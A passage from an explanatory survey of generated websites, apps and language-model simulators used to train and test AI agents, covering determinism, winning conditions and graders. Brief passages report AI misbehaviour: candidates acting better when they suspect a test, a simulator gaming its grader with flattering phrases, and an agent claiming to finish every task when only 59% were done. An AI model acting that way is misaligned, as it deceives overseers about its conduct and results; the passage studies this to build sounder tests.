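VeriEnv writes a site first and then works out which tasks are possible. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reverse the order in *AutoWebWorld*. They wanted solved tasks for training, and they start with a finite state machine, a complete list of the states a site can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. GPT-5.1 writes this specification from a theme and the name of a reference website. Another GPT-5.1 agent checks it, for example to make sure that every goal is reachable, and a third revises it until it passes.

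The state has two parts, s = (p, σ). Here p is the current page, and σ is a list of the values that matter on that page, such as a search term or the contents of a cart. The transition rule T has three cases:

T(s, a) = s, if the conditions for action a are not met

T(s, a) = (p, Apply(σ, eff(s, a))), if the action stays on the same page

T(s, a) = (p′, Init(p′) ⊕ Carry(σ′)), if the action opens a new page p′

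In the second case, the action's effect, eff(s, a), changes some of the values in σ. In the third, the rule gives the new page its default values, then merges in the values that should carry over from the updated list σ′, such as the selected product.

On a product page, for example, σ might record a size and a color, both empty at first. "Add to cart" requires both, so clicking it before choosing them changes nothing. A search program tries every sequence of one action, then every sequence of two, and so on, until it finds a three-step solution: choose a size, choose a color, add to cart. Because it tries shorter sequences first, the first solution it finds is the shortest.

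Gemini 3 Pro then turns the specification into a website. Each button and field has the same identifier in the specification and on the page, so a program can convert a path into clicks and typing. The search guarantees that every path is valid in the specification, but the website's code may contain mistakes. Wu and colleagues therefore replay each path in a browser and discard it if a step fails. This should catch a missing button but may not catch one that works but displays the wrong price.

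The specification can also include cookie notices and requests for the user's location. In one published path, the candidate must accept cookies before doing anything else. The notice is part of the state, so it appears at the same point in every run, unlike WebForge's pop-up, which appears at random times.

The result was 29 websites and 11,663 solved paths, at about $0.04 per path. Many paths solve the same task in different ways, and keeping one per task leaves 1,215. Writing the specifications and websites cost $109.36, or about $3.77 per site, close to the cost of a VeriEnv copy.

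Wu and colleagues also used the sites as a test. On 25 tasks from two sites modeled on Quora and GitHub, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, completed five, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed four. Both scored higher on WebVoyager's live sites, and the researchers conclude that the generated sites aren't trivially easy. But the tasks were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how realistic the sites are.

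### GUI-Genesis: one small app per task

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) generates a separate small web app for each training task rather than a whole website. These apps are modeled on mini-apps that people use inside WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, to order food or book rides, for example.

An agent first attempts the task in the real app while the system records its screenshots and actions. The attempt doesn't have to succeed, because even a failed one shows what the app looks like and how its pages connect. A coding model then receives the recording and the task and writes an app with only the functions the task needs. The model's instructions require a phone-sized screen, a local database in place of network requests, and some wrong options so that the right one isn't obvious.

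The app's code includes a function that calculates the reward from the app's own stored state. For the task "order a beef burger without onions", the example in the paper is:

r = α · [the cart contains a burger] + (1 − α) · [the cart contains no onion]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if false. With α = 0.5, an agent that puts a burger with onions in the cart gets half the reward. An agent that does nothing also gets half, because an empty cart contains no onion. This would be a serious flaw in a test that gave partial credit, but Cao and colleagues count a task as successful only if the reward is 1.

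The coding model also writes a script that tries to complete the task in the new app. If the script fails, the model tries again, up to five times in total. Of the 1,118 apps, 82.65% eventually passed. Cao and colleagues kept the last version of the remaining apps, about 194, so that they could compare training in real and generated apps on the same tasks. The task may be impossible to complete in some of these. That is tolerable in training, but a test should leave out the apps that never passed.

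| System | What goes in | What comes out | What the design guarantees | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebForge | A domain and a difficulty level | A static site with one task and its answer | Outside changes can't alter the site's content | Testing |
| VeriEnv | Screenshots of an existing website | A site with a database, an SDK and about 50 tasks | The checkers get their answers from the site's own data | Training |
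| AutoWebWorld | A theme and the name of a website | A specification, a site and many solved tasks | Every path is valid in the specification | Training, with a small trial as a test |
| GUI-Genesis | A task and a recorded attempt at it | One small app with a reward function | The reward depends on the app's state, not on a judgment of screenshots | Training |

None of these designs guarantees that the pages will behave as intended in a browser, so all four systems test them afterward.

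### Realism, repeatability and scale

Yuan and colleagues claim to have solved the benchmark trilemma, and the evidence is strongest for scale. WebForge produced 934 usable tasks without human annotation, and the other systems can build a site for a few dollars or less. Repeatability is also much better than on the live web, apart from details such as the random pop-up, but realism is harder to establish.

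A self-contained site leaves out whatever depends on the rest of the world. Yuan and colleagues give the examples of live stock prices and flight availability, several people editing a document at once, and records that a server keeps between sessions. They also note that a real shop may have millions of products, while a WebForge site has tens or hundreds. VeriEnv's copies do have servers and databases, but they handle video and documents poorly, and Chae and colleagues exclude payments. Much of the copies' content is also filler. A copy of the game news site IGN has a deal titled "Outside goal official defense", and a recipe site lists a gluten-free cinnamon crumb cake as Korean. Common sense would therefore be less useful for judging search results on these sites than on real ones.

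Live tests also have gaps. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of 420 tasks on live websites, excludes real purchases and sending email, partly for safety. A wedding booking with a deposit would be hard to include in such a test, but even an imperfect copy of a website can help measure how agents handle actions like these.

A copy can also look right without working properly. In *WebAnything*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt real websites automatically and compared the results with copies that people had made with the help of coding agents. Human judges compared 14 pages blind and found the automatic copies closer to the originals on 12, with two ties. But the automatic copies passed only 63.3% of the functional tests, compared with 76.7% for the copies people had made. The researchers also ran 33 functional tests on five VeriEnv sites, which passed 21, while their own versions passed 29. They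 had an interest in the result because VeriEnv is a competing system, but VeriEnv did better on one of the five sites, LinkedIn.

The more important question for a benchmark is whether an agent's score on generated sites predicts its performance on real ones. Yuan and colleagues didn't test this directly. They point out that WebForge ranks Gemini 3 Pro above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and that a separate benchmark ranks it above Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. This is weak evidence, because three models can be ranked in only six orders, and the two benchmarks tested different GPT models.

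Cao and colleagues tested agents on the same 149 tasks in real and generated apps. Before reinforcement learning, their agent completed 55 tasks in the real apps and 58 in the generated ones. After training in generated apps, it completed 63 in the real apps and 73 in the generated ones. The agent improved in both settings, but the generated apps overstated the gain (15 tasks rather than 8), perhaps because it had partly learned habits that work only in generated apps. An agent trained in the real apps completed 61 tasks in the real apps and 66 in the generated ones. The three agents ranked in the same order in both settings, though the top two were only two tasks apart in the real apps.

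Absolute scores can differ much more. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on generated websites and recordings of real ones. The model completed 70.6% of tasks on new generated sites but only 39.2% of those in Online-Mind2Web, a test on live sites. Some of the gap must come from differences between the tasks. Training raised the score by 13.7 points on the generated sites and 10.6 on the live ones, so progress on one carried over to the other.

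The most direct evidence comes from online shops. In *ShopGym*, Savadikar, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built anonymous "twins" of live shops, with similar navigation and filters but invented brands and products, and gave agents paired tasks on both versions. Success rates on the twins closely tracked those on the live shops, and agents showed similar strengths and mistakes. Each generated shop cost about $60, many times more than a VeriEnv or AutoWebWorld site, and still needed some human work. The result covers only shopping, where most sites have the same few parts, and the researchers don't consider the twins a complete replacement for live tests.

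## Keeping state and making runs repeatable

Two agents that take the same actions in the same shop should get the same score. Unlike a live site, a generated environment can ensure this, but only if its code is deterministic.

An environment is deterministic if the same starting state, seed and actions always give the same states and the same score. The seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output looks random but follows entirely from the seed. In symbols:

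(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) = T(s_t, g_t, a_t)

Here s is the state of the environment, a is the candidate's action and g is the internal state of the random number generator, which the seed sets at the start. Li and colleagues' survey of agent environments uses a looser definition, in which the transition rule gives a probability for each possible next state. With g included, the rule gives a single next state. The candidate can't see g, so it still can't be sure of the outcome, but anyone who reruns the test with the same seed and actions gets the same result.

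### Chance in the environment and in the candidate

In some levels of AutoEnv's Connect Four, the opponent is designed to play up to 10% of its moves at random. With a fixed seed, it should make the same random moves whenever a candidate plays the same game.

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee that two candidates get the same luck, though. Suppose a game uses one random number generator both to roll dice and to vary its descriptions of a room. A candidate that looks around before rolling uses up one of the generator's numbers, so it gets a different roll from a candidate that rolls immediately. Both runs are repeatable, but one candidate may have had better rolls. Giving the dice their own generator avoids this, because the first roll is then the same for every candidate.

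A candidate might win with the dice rolls from one seed and lose with those from most others, so a test that deliberately includes chance needs several seeds, and every candidate should play the same ones.

The candidate adds randomness of its own, because language models usually choose their words by sampling. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) reports repeated runs on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks. The largest model completed 61.7% of the retail tasks when one attempt counted, but 38.6% when it had to succeed in all three attempts. The second figure would have been 61.7% if the model had always solved the same tasks, and 23.5% if each attempt had been an independent 61.7% chance. It falls between the two, so success depended partly on the task and partly on luck.

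Some of that luck may have come from the environment, because another language model played the customer. Replaying a recorded list of actions separates the environment's variation from the candidate's. The candidate makes no choices during a replay, so any change in the result comes from the environment.

### Replay tests for generated code

An author model can easily write code that runs without errors but gives different results each time. The usual causes need slightly different replays to expose them:

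| Cause | Example | Replay test |
|---|---|---|
| Unseeded random calls | The level generator uses the seed, but the opponent uses a separate generator without one | Replay the actions in two new processes with the same seed |
| Clocks | A discount expires at midnight, or a pop-up appears after some seconds | Replay with the computer's clock a month ahead, then with pauses between actions |
| Network access | A page gets an exchange rate from another site | Record a run with the network on and replay it with the network off |
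| Incomplete resets | `reset` returns the player to the study but leaves the drawer open | Play a different run, reset, replay, and compare with a replay in a new process |
| State shared between runs | Two runs write to the same database or Python list | Replay two runs at once, alternating their actions, and compare each with the same run on its own |

After every action, the test should save a hash of the full state, including what the candidate can't see. A hash is a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the state does. When two runs are compared, the first mismatched hash shows where they diverged. Comparing only the final scores would miss many faults, since a candidate can win despite a difference that would have mattered to another candidate.

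New processes matter because each one may list the words in a Python set in a different order. If a game places the key in the "first" room of a set, the key can move between runs even though the code uses no random numbers.

The clock test can expose faults that take months to appear. WebForge's wedding task asks for a date in May 2026. If its calendar rejected past dates, the task would have become impossible in June without any change to the code. Pop-ups are harder to make repeatable because a seed isn't enough. Even if the seed always sets the delay to nine seconds, a fast candidate may have reached the booking form by then while a slow one is still on the homepage. Triggering the pop-up after a fixed number of actions solves this but is somewhat less realistic.

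Resets can fail by changing too little or too much. WebForge's sites keep bookings in the browser's storage, so a new run needs a clean browser. VeriEnv's resets changed too much because they refilled the database with new random data.

Replays can show that an environment is not deterministic, but they can't prove that it is deterministic. A fault that affects 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 replays. A replay checks only the code that its actions reach, so the recordings should include failed and random actions as well as the reference solution. A deterministic environment can still be wrong, for example if a locked door opens without its key every time.

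### Why actions need lasting consequences

An environment is easiest to repeat if its state never changes. But then 20 turns test little more than 20 single-turn questions would, because the order of the turns doesn't matter and an early mistake can't affect later turns.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* classifies web search as stateless and computer terminals as stateful. A bad command in a terminal can delete the file that the agent needs next, while a bad search query does no damage. A search agent still has to plan, because it must combine what it finds.

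A variation on the key-and-door game shows the difference. One old key now opens both a chest and the door, but it snaps after a single use.

| Action | What the candidate reads | What changes, apart from the action count |
|---|---|---|
| Take key | Taken. | The candidate holds the key |
| Unlock chest | The chest opens. It is empty. | The key breaks |
| Look | A study with an open chest and a locked door | Nothing |
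| Unlock door | The key has snapped. | Nothing |

After the second action, the broken key is hidden state because nothing on the screen mentions it. The action is irreversible because there is no other key, and its effect is delayed because the candidate discovers it only at the door. The level would test luck if the candidate couldn't learn of the danger beforehand, so the author should make that possible, perhaps by having "examine key" describe a deep crack.

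If the program did not record the break, the door would open anyway. A candidate that wasted the key would then do as well on the test as one that examined it first.

The final state doesn't always contain enough information either. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a courier who brings a card to a gate and a guard who uses it to open the gate. The gate could end up open even if the courier never handed over the card. To catch this, the environment has to log events in order as well as keep the latest state.

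### Worlds that a language model simulates turn by turn

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) used a collection of state changes from text games to test whether GPT-4 could act as the environment itself, and found that it was still unreliable.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* introduced models trained specifically for this job on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The model receives a description of its role, a list of possible actions and, if available, the starting state, along with examples and special instructions. After each action by the candidate, it reasons at length and writes what the candidate would see.

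One set of instructions describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. When the candidate installs a large software package, the download must succeed, but unpacking it must fail for lack of space. Later commands must show a full disk and the downloaded file. No real disk exists, so the model has to work out all of this from the text each time.

A language model can't calculate some program outputs. For example, a script with a seeded random number generator prints the same numbers every time it runs on a real computer, but a language model can't work out those numbers. In one published example, the Qwen model identified this limit and generated output that matched only the expected format.

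The benchmark that accompanies these models makes similar allowances. File contents have to match the real ones, but timestamps and process numbers only have to be plausible. This is reasonable for a single observation, but if a candidate needs a process number for its next command, the simulator has to store the number it generated.

With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model averaged 58.7 out of 100, just above GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The best score for any model was about 70 for software tools but only 38 for web search, where a simulator would have to reproduce the contents of pages that keep changing. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, GPT-5.6, a newer general model, scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.4, averaging 59.7 compared with 57.9 on four of the benchmark's seven domains.

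### How errors build up over long runs

These scores are for single turns, each with an accurate history. In a full run, the simulator's own mistakes become part of the history. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) reports how often simulators passed checks on their simulated state. For simulators that can fill in text in any order, the pass rate fell from 96.8% in the first five turns to 91.7% after turn 25. For those that write from left to right, as most language models do, it fell from 96.1% to 89.4%.

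Small error rates add up over many turns. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of an error, only 28% of 25-turn runs would be error-free.

A candidate can also succeed in a simulated world for the wrong reasons. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* tested this with two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (laboratory tasks). An agent played each task in the real game and in a simulation, and the researchers then replayed its actions from the simulation in the real game. They compared simulations run by an ordinary prompted model with simulations run by Trace2Env, which stores the state separately and consults rules and examples drawn from recordings of the real game.

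| Game and simulator | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, prompted model | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld, prompted model | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| ScienceWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

The prompted model made the tasks look slightly easier than they were, yet almost none of the ALFWorld solutions worked in the real game. In one example, the agent used the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't support. The prompted model's output showed the object in place, and its later outputs were consistent with that mistake. Trace2Env left the object in the agent's hands, and the agent found the correct command, "move".

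Many household tasks end with putting something somewhere, so this one wrong rule could explain much of the 3%. If so, ignorance of the game's commands was a bigger problem than forgetting. *From Word to World* (2025) supports this reading. A Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned as a simulator kept 96% of the real success rate in ALFWorld, 91% in ScienceWorld and 92% in TextWorld. But this training needs recordings from the real game, and a researcher who has the game can usually test agents in it directly.

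*From Word to World* found that simulators drifted more in open-ended worlds, but that starting a simulation with real search results raised its consistency from 56% to nearly 100% for one agent.

Chen and colleagues also measured how models' predictions get worse over a run. The models forecast how a small world would change under fixed rules, and a program compared each forecast with what happened. When the models had the rules but no feedback, their accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.44 (1 is perfect). With only a rough description of the rules, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04, though some of that failure was inevitable because the description left out details needed to calculate exact values. When the models saw the true changes after each step, accuracy fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, even with the rough description. This is a good reason to have a program store the true state and give it back to the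 model at every turn.

The best measure of a simulator also depends on its use. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that a predicted page can closely resemble the real one and still lead an agent to a different decision. On a product page, for example, a changed price may affect the decision more than a changed adjective.

### Repeating a simulated run

A simulator can stay consistent within each run and still produce different results from one run to the next. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, recommends reporting long-run consistency and repeatability separately, because neither is evidence of the other.

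In the system that Li, Inan and colleagues built for training, OpenAI's o4-mini plays the environment at a temperature of 1.0 and also decides whether the agent succeeded. In one of their examples, an agent asks for a customer's details, but the simulator has no such record, so it makes up a plausible one with an email address, a date of birth and a payment card. Another run could produce a different date of birth, which could change the right answer if the task involved a discount for older customers.

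In training, this variety may do no harm. On two sets of office tasks, an agent trained with the simulator scored 64.7% and 34.5%, compared with 60.8% and 28.6% for one trained in the real environment. The researchers suggest that the simulator's error messages helped. The real software's messages were short and fixed, while the simulator's gave the reason an action failed, such as a meeting overlapping with a lunch break. A test with such messages would be easier than the real software.

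Setting the temperature to 0 makes a simulator choose its most likely word each time, but small numerical differences between computers can still change the output. A more reliable method is to save every response with the full history that led to it, and reuse that response when a later candidate produces the same history. This makes replays exact, although a candidate that does anything new still gets a new response. Researchers also need to keep a copy of the simulator model, since the test would change if the provider updated or withdrew it.

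### What simulation adds

*Qwen-AgentWorld* says its approach "trades determinism for generality". The generality is most useful in domains that are impractical to code, such as a search engine with an answer for any query, a company's private software, or operations that no one could safely undo. Researchers can also describe in words specific difficulties to add to the simulator, such as a tool that sometimes fails or returns only the first page of its results.

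The Qwen team built 1,000 fictional settings for training search agents, each based on a database of 300 to 500 rows of made-up facts. An agent can't answer questions about these settings from memory, so it has to search. Made-up facts would be just as useful in a test, since they can't have appeared in a model's training data unless the test itself leaked.

But how the simulator writes search results affects which strategies work. The team instructed it to write results that hint at an answer without giving it. Agents trained this way went from opening about 2.5 full pages per task to about 4, while agents trained with a real search engine went down to about 1.5, because real results often contained enough information. A test with the same instruction would penalize an agent for relying on short results, even though that often works on the real web.

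### Behavioral tests and candidates that notice the setting is artificial

Simulation is especially useful for testing what a model chooses to do when it has a chance to misbehave, such as by hiding fraud at its company or disabling the software that monitors it. Researchers can't arrange these situations in a real company, and coding a whole company for each scenario would take too long. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, instead uses a language model called the "auditor" to play the user and make up the results of the tools that the candidate calls. Another model then reads the transcript and scores the candidate's behavior.

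A candidate that realizes the company is fictional may behave better than it would in a real one, or may treat the test as a game. This weakens these tests more than it weakens tests of ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said during Anthropic's tests that it thought it was being tested.

Suppose a candidate model would misbehave in 10% of real cases but in only 1% of cases that it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the simulated cases, misbehavior will appear in 5.5% of them, a little over half the true rate. Comparing runs where the candidate says it suspects a test with the other runs gives only a rough correction, because a candidate can be suspicious without saying so, and the least realistic scenarios may differ in other ways.

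Simulators leave many clues that their output is invented. The customer in the example from Li, Inan and colleagues lives at "123 Main St", a common placeholder address. Error messages can also be unusually helpful. The Qwen team found during training that its simulator had learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", apparently to raise its score from the model grading it. The team's countermeasures included checking some outputs with fixed rules.

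Language models can also learn to look for such clues. To choose a judge for their benchmark, the Qwen team showed several models a real observation and a simulated one and asked which was real. A candidate never sees the real version for comparison, which makes its task harder, but it sees many turns in a row.

Recordings of real systems can make a simulated environment more realistic. Trace2Env sometimes uses a recorded response only as a guide to format, so that a simulated error looks like a real one without copying facts from an old run. Writing the environment in code doesn't guarantee realism, since a coded website with nonsensical products or four identical venue pages also looks artificial.

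### Running ordinary actions as code and using a model for the rest

An environment can combine code with a model, as *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does in websites built for training. Most actions on a website, such as scrolling, opening a menu or typing in a field, don't change any stored records, so ordinary code handles them. The site calls a model only when an action reaches a marked event, such as adding a product to a cart or submitting an order.

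The transition rule has two cases:

s_{k+1} = F_det(s_k, a_k), if the action triggers no marker

s_{k+1} = F_mark(s_k, a_k, δ_k), if the action triggers a marker m

Here F_det is ordinary code, and δ_k is the change to the stored records. The model first proposes a change, δ̂_k, and a program then checks it:

δ_k = δ̂_k if the proposal passes every check for marker m, and ⊥ otherwise

The symbol ⊥ means that the program has rejected the proposal. The state then stays as it was, and the environment logs the failure.

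Each marker specifies which button triggers it, what must be true beforehand, which records the model may read, which it may change, and what form the change must take. Suppose a candidate clicks "Add to cart" for a $24.99 wireless mouse. The model may read the mouse's price and change the cart. The program checks that the conditions for the event hold, the model's proposed change uses only permitted records, the new values have the right type, and the result obeys the site's general rules. Code then redraws the page from the updated records, so the page and the database should agree.

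The published formula for permitted records has a gap. It requires every record that a proposal reads or changes to appear in either of the two lists, so a proposal that changed the price of the mouse would pass, even though the event should only read the price. One of the site's general rules might still catch the change, but a safer check would compare changes only with the list of records that the model may change.

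Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of running their websites:

| Method | Tokens from the model per run | Agreement with a reference run |
|---|---|---|
| A model simulates every action | 22,400 | 97.1% |
| Code only, with no changes to stored records | None | 71.5% |
| A model at marked events, without checks | 3,600 | 88.2% |
| A model at marked events, with checks | 3,900 | 96.3% |

The checks added little overhead and brought the results close to those of a full simulation. The method completed 1,820 runs per hour, compared with 210 when a model simulated every action.

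The code-only method is too weak for a fair comparison, however, because it can't put anything in a cart. VeriEnv and AutoWebWorld handle such actions with ordinary code, which costs nothing extra to run and gives the same result each time. For simple events like these, a model adds a source of error with little benefit. A model would be more useful where the outcome is hard to specify in advance, such as how a shop responds to a customer's written complaint. The method also saves less in applications where nearly every action changes a record.

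In a test, the marked events would be the main remaining source of variation, since a model might propose different changes in two otherwise identical runs. Saving each accepted change with the state and action that produced it would solve this, as it does for full simulations.

The checks establish only that a change is allowed. If a candidate orders one mouse and the model puts two in the cart, the proposed change passes because it sets a permitted record to a valid number, unless someone has written a rule about quantities. The candidate would then fail the task despite acting correctly, and a saved copy of the mistake would make it fail the same way every time.

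## Winning conditions and graders

A repeatable run can still get the wrong score. The winning condition may not match the instructions, or the grader may check the wrong place for evidence of success. Both people and models make these mistakes when they write tests.

### Four requirements

Let h be a run, meaning everything that happens from the candidate's first action to its last, and let h₀ be the run in which the candidate does nothing. V is the set of runs that do what the instructions ask, and N is the limit on actions. W(h) is 1 if the winning condition holds for run h and 0 if it doesn't. A good condition is:

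- false at the start: W(h₀) = 0
- reachable: W(h) = 1 for at least one run of N actions or fewer
- true for every valid solution: W(h) = 1 whenever h is in V (otherwise there are false fails)
- false for every invalid solution: W(h) = 0 whenever h is not in V (otherwise there are false passes)

If doing nothing isn't a valid solution and some valid solution exists, a winning condition that accepts every valid run and rejects every invalid one must be false at the start and reachable. Nobody can try every run, but one run is enough to check that the condition is false at the start, and one more is enough to check that it can be reached.

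Suppose an author model gives the key-and-door game the winning condition "the door is unlocked".

| Requirement | In the original level | In other levels of the same game |
|---|---|---|
| False at the start | Met, because the door starts locked | Fails if the door starts unlocked |
| Reachable | Met after three actions | Fails if the drawer is empty |
| True for every valid solution | Met, because the door is the only way into the hall | Fails if a candidate can climb through a window instead |
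| False for every invalid solution | Fails, because a candidate can unlock the door and stay in the study | Fails in the same way |

Playing the reference solution would not expose the fault, because that solution also unlocks the door. A level generator can turn a condition with one fault into one with several, so the author has to check the condition on every level.

In the original level, the candidate should win if it is standing in the hall after at most six actions. In the level with the window, the right winning condition depends on the instructions. If the instructions are only to enter the hall, the window is a valid route. If they are to unlock the door and go through it, the candidate's position is not enough evidence that it did so.

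Generated instructions and conditions can also disagree about small details. In the dream game from AutoEnv, by Zhang and colleagues, the objective is to reach the portal "within 40 steps", but the printed reward rule requires reaching it "before step 40". A candidate that arrives on its fortieth step meets the objective but could still score 0.

### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench is a hand-built test in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. τ-bench counted these tasks as successes if the database had not changed by the end of the conversation. That condition is already true at the start.

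In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty replies. It scored 38% on the airline tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Only 6% of the retail tasks had the same flaw.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two properties that a test needs. A test has outcome validity if the grader correctly judges whether the candidate did the task, and task validity if a candidate can do the task only when it has the ability being measured. The impossible airline tasks lack task validity, because an agent can leave the database unchanged without understanding anything about tickets. A better winning condition would also require the agent to look up the booking and tell the customer that the change isn't allowed.

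### What the grader reads

A grader can check the final state of the environment, events during the run, an answer that the candidate reports, or a code that the site computes from what the candidate has done.

| The grader checks | A wrong run can pass if | A valid run can fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | The state leaves out something that matters, such as how the door came open | The task has several correct end states and the grader knows only one |
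| Events | The log records an attempt as if it had succeeded | The grader requires a step that the task doesn't need |
| Reported answer | The candidate guesses, or lists every possible answer | The candidate words the answer differently |
| Computed code | The candidate finds the code in the site's files | The code depends on details that the instructions leave open |

A check on the final state works well when the task is to change something, but it should also cover what the candidate was supposed to leave alone. If a candidate books the right venue but also cancels someone else's booking, a grader that checks only the new booking will pass the candidate.

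Logged events can show how a candidate reached the final state, but only if the log is accurate. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. For one type of attack, its grader searched the database log for a command that makes the database pause. The command appeared in the log even if the database never ran it. Zhu and colleagues found that this flaw overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points.

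When an agent must report an answer, an exact text comparison may reject "11440 dollars" because the stored answer is "$11,440". Searching for the stored answer inside a longer reply avoids some of these false failures but creates false passes. A reply of "not 90%" would pass if the stored answer were "90%", and an agent that printed the whole database would pass a small share of τ-bench tasks. Using a model as the grader can handle differences in wording better, but the model has its own biases. In WebArena, the model that graded answers accepted an empty reply when the stored answer was "N/A".

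In some WebForge tasks, a script on the site computes a code from the candidate's accumulated choices and displays it for the candidate to report. This allows the state to be checked by comparing short answers. After mistakes, the site can display convincing but wrong codes. Yuan and colleagues still use a model to compare the reported answer with the stored one, but the comparison is simple. Other tasks have direct answers, such as a price, or combine a direct answer with a code.

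In the wedding task, one of the mixed tasks, the candidate has to report a confirmation code and a total. The total can't show whether the candidate chose the right day, because May 16, the only Saturday that qualifies, costs $11,440, the same as Monday, May 18. The code can show this only if the site gives different codes for different kinds of booking. But the code shouldn't change with details such as the contact name, because correct bookings would then produce many different codes and the grader would reject most of them. The script should first check the winning condition and then display the same code for every booking that meets it.

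### Event checks in WebPageBench

*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) is an evaluation that relies entirely on events. It has 152 tasks on six imitation websites in Russian, including a bookstore, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. People wrote the original 65 tasks, and a program generated the other 87 by changing the interface.

When a candidate selects a ticket or adds a book to the basket, the page records an event with its details. Each task lists the events it requires, 3.4 on average. One task is to buy an economy rail ticket from Moscow to St. Petersburg. It has seven conditions: the two cities, the date, the train, the fare, adding the ticket to the basket and a successful payment. A candidate that chooses only the wrong fare meets six of them but scores 0.

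The events stay the same when the interface changes. A hotel site may let visitors choose the number of guests with buttons, a menu or a pop-up, but it records the same event in each case. A grader that checked for a particular button on the page would need a new rule for each version.

One matching event anywhere in the run satisfies most conditions. For quantities, the grader uses the last recorded value, because a candidate can change them. If the task asks for two books and the candidate adds two and then a third, the run fails. By default, the published rules don't use the last recorded value for other choices. A candidate could therefore select the economy fare, switch to a more expensive one and pay, and still meet the fare condition, unless another condition rules out the switch.

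The grader also checks each condition separately, so it can't test whether two events happened in the right order. This usually doesn't matter when the site enforces the order, for example by requiring users to choose a train before paying. It would matter in a task such as saving a backup before deleting a file.

The grader ignores what the candidate says about its own success, so Emelyanov and colleagues could compare candidates' reports with the grader's results. The reports could be too high or too low. GPT-5.6-luna, connected to the browser through software called OpenManus, reported finishing every task, but the events confirmed only 59%. Gemini-3.8-flash, using different software called OpenHands, reported finishing 46% of the tasks but had completed 57%.

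### AutoGym: write the criteria first, compute the answer last

In many generated tests, a model writes a task and then works out what the right answer should be. Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, reverse part of this order. They built AutoGym for training, though they also use its tasks to compare models. It works in five steps:

1. A model writes a blueprint, which describes the solution, the information it needs, the criteria for success and any misleading details that make the task harder.
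2. A check makes sure that the candidate can find everything the request leaves out and that its tools are sufficient.
3. AutoGym builds the environment from the blueprint.
4. It computes the correct answer by carrying out the blueprint's solution on the finished environment.
5. It builds the grader from that answer and the criteria.

In the published example, a purchasing manager at a manufacturer suspects that a report about suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region was too positive. The manager asks the candidate to check "whether they're actually hitting the mark this quarter". The environment has a table of 800 deliveries and another of 200 company policies. The candidate has to select this quarter's metals deliveries from the region, calculate how many were on time and find the relevant standard.

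AutoGym performs the same calculation on the finished tables. It finds 96 relevant deliveries, of which 78 were on time:

78 / 96 = 0.8125 = 81.25%

The suppliers are not meeting the 90% standard. If the model had planned for 78 on-time deliveries but put only 77 in the table, the computed answer would have been 80.2%, and the grader would still have matched the data.

The blueprint also includes four traps. Eight deliveries list the Asia-Pacific region, but their suppliers have moved to another region. Twelve deliveries use an outdated name for the metals category. Another policy sets an 85% standard for something other than punctuality. The delivery table shows only 50 rows at a time, so the 96 deliveries span two pages.

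The grader requires a candidate to report an on-time rate within one percentage point of 81.25%, give the standard as 90%, and conclude that the suppliers fall short. The conclusion alone would be weak evidence, because a candidate that used the 85% standard would reach it too. The rate can also be right by accident. If late deliveries are spread evenly, about 41 of the 50 deliveries on the first page, or 82%, will be on time, so a candidate that never opened the second page could still report an acceptable rate.

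The published grader therefore also checks the candidate's method, including whether it read past the first 50 rows and left out the misleading records. These checks prevent false passes but may also fail correct work. One requires the candidate to apply all three filters "simultaneously", although filtering by region, category and quarter in turn gives the same 96 deliveries. The rate isn't part of the request either, so a manager might be satisfied with "No, they're below the 90% standard", but the grader would reject that answer for omitting the rate.

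Under AutoGym's rule for fair difficulty, the request and the parts of the environment that the candidate can access must together contain enough information to meet the criteria. The request in this example mentions neither metals nor a particular quarter, so the environment must show that this manager buys metals. Otherwise, the candidate could reasonably include every supplier in the region.

Computing the answer also can't correct a wrong method. If the blueprint failed to exclude the eight deliveries from suppliers that had moved, the rate would be wrong even if the arithmetic was right. AutoGym runs a separate check for wrong methods and for other equally defensible answers. When it finds a fault, it repairs the faulty part of the task, but it doesn't change a valid task just because agents fail it.

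In one set of 350 office tasks, 57% initially seemed hard for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that its average score over eight attempts was below 0.30. After three rounds of repairs, Noronha and colleagues kept 280 tasks, and only 39% of those were hard. Much of the original difficulty had come from faulty environments, answers or graders. People inspected all the remaining tasks, so the result doesn't show that automatic repair would have been enough.

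### Partial scores and results above 100%

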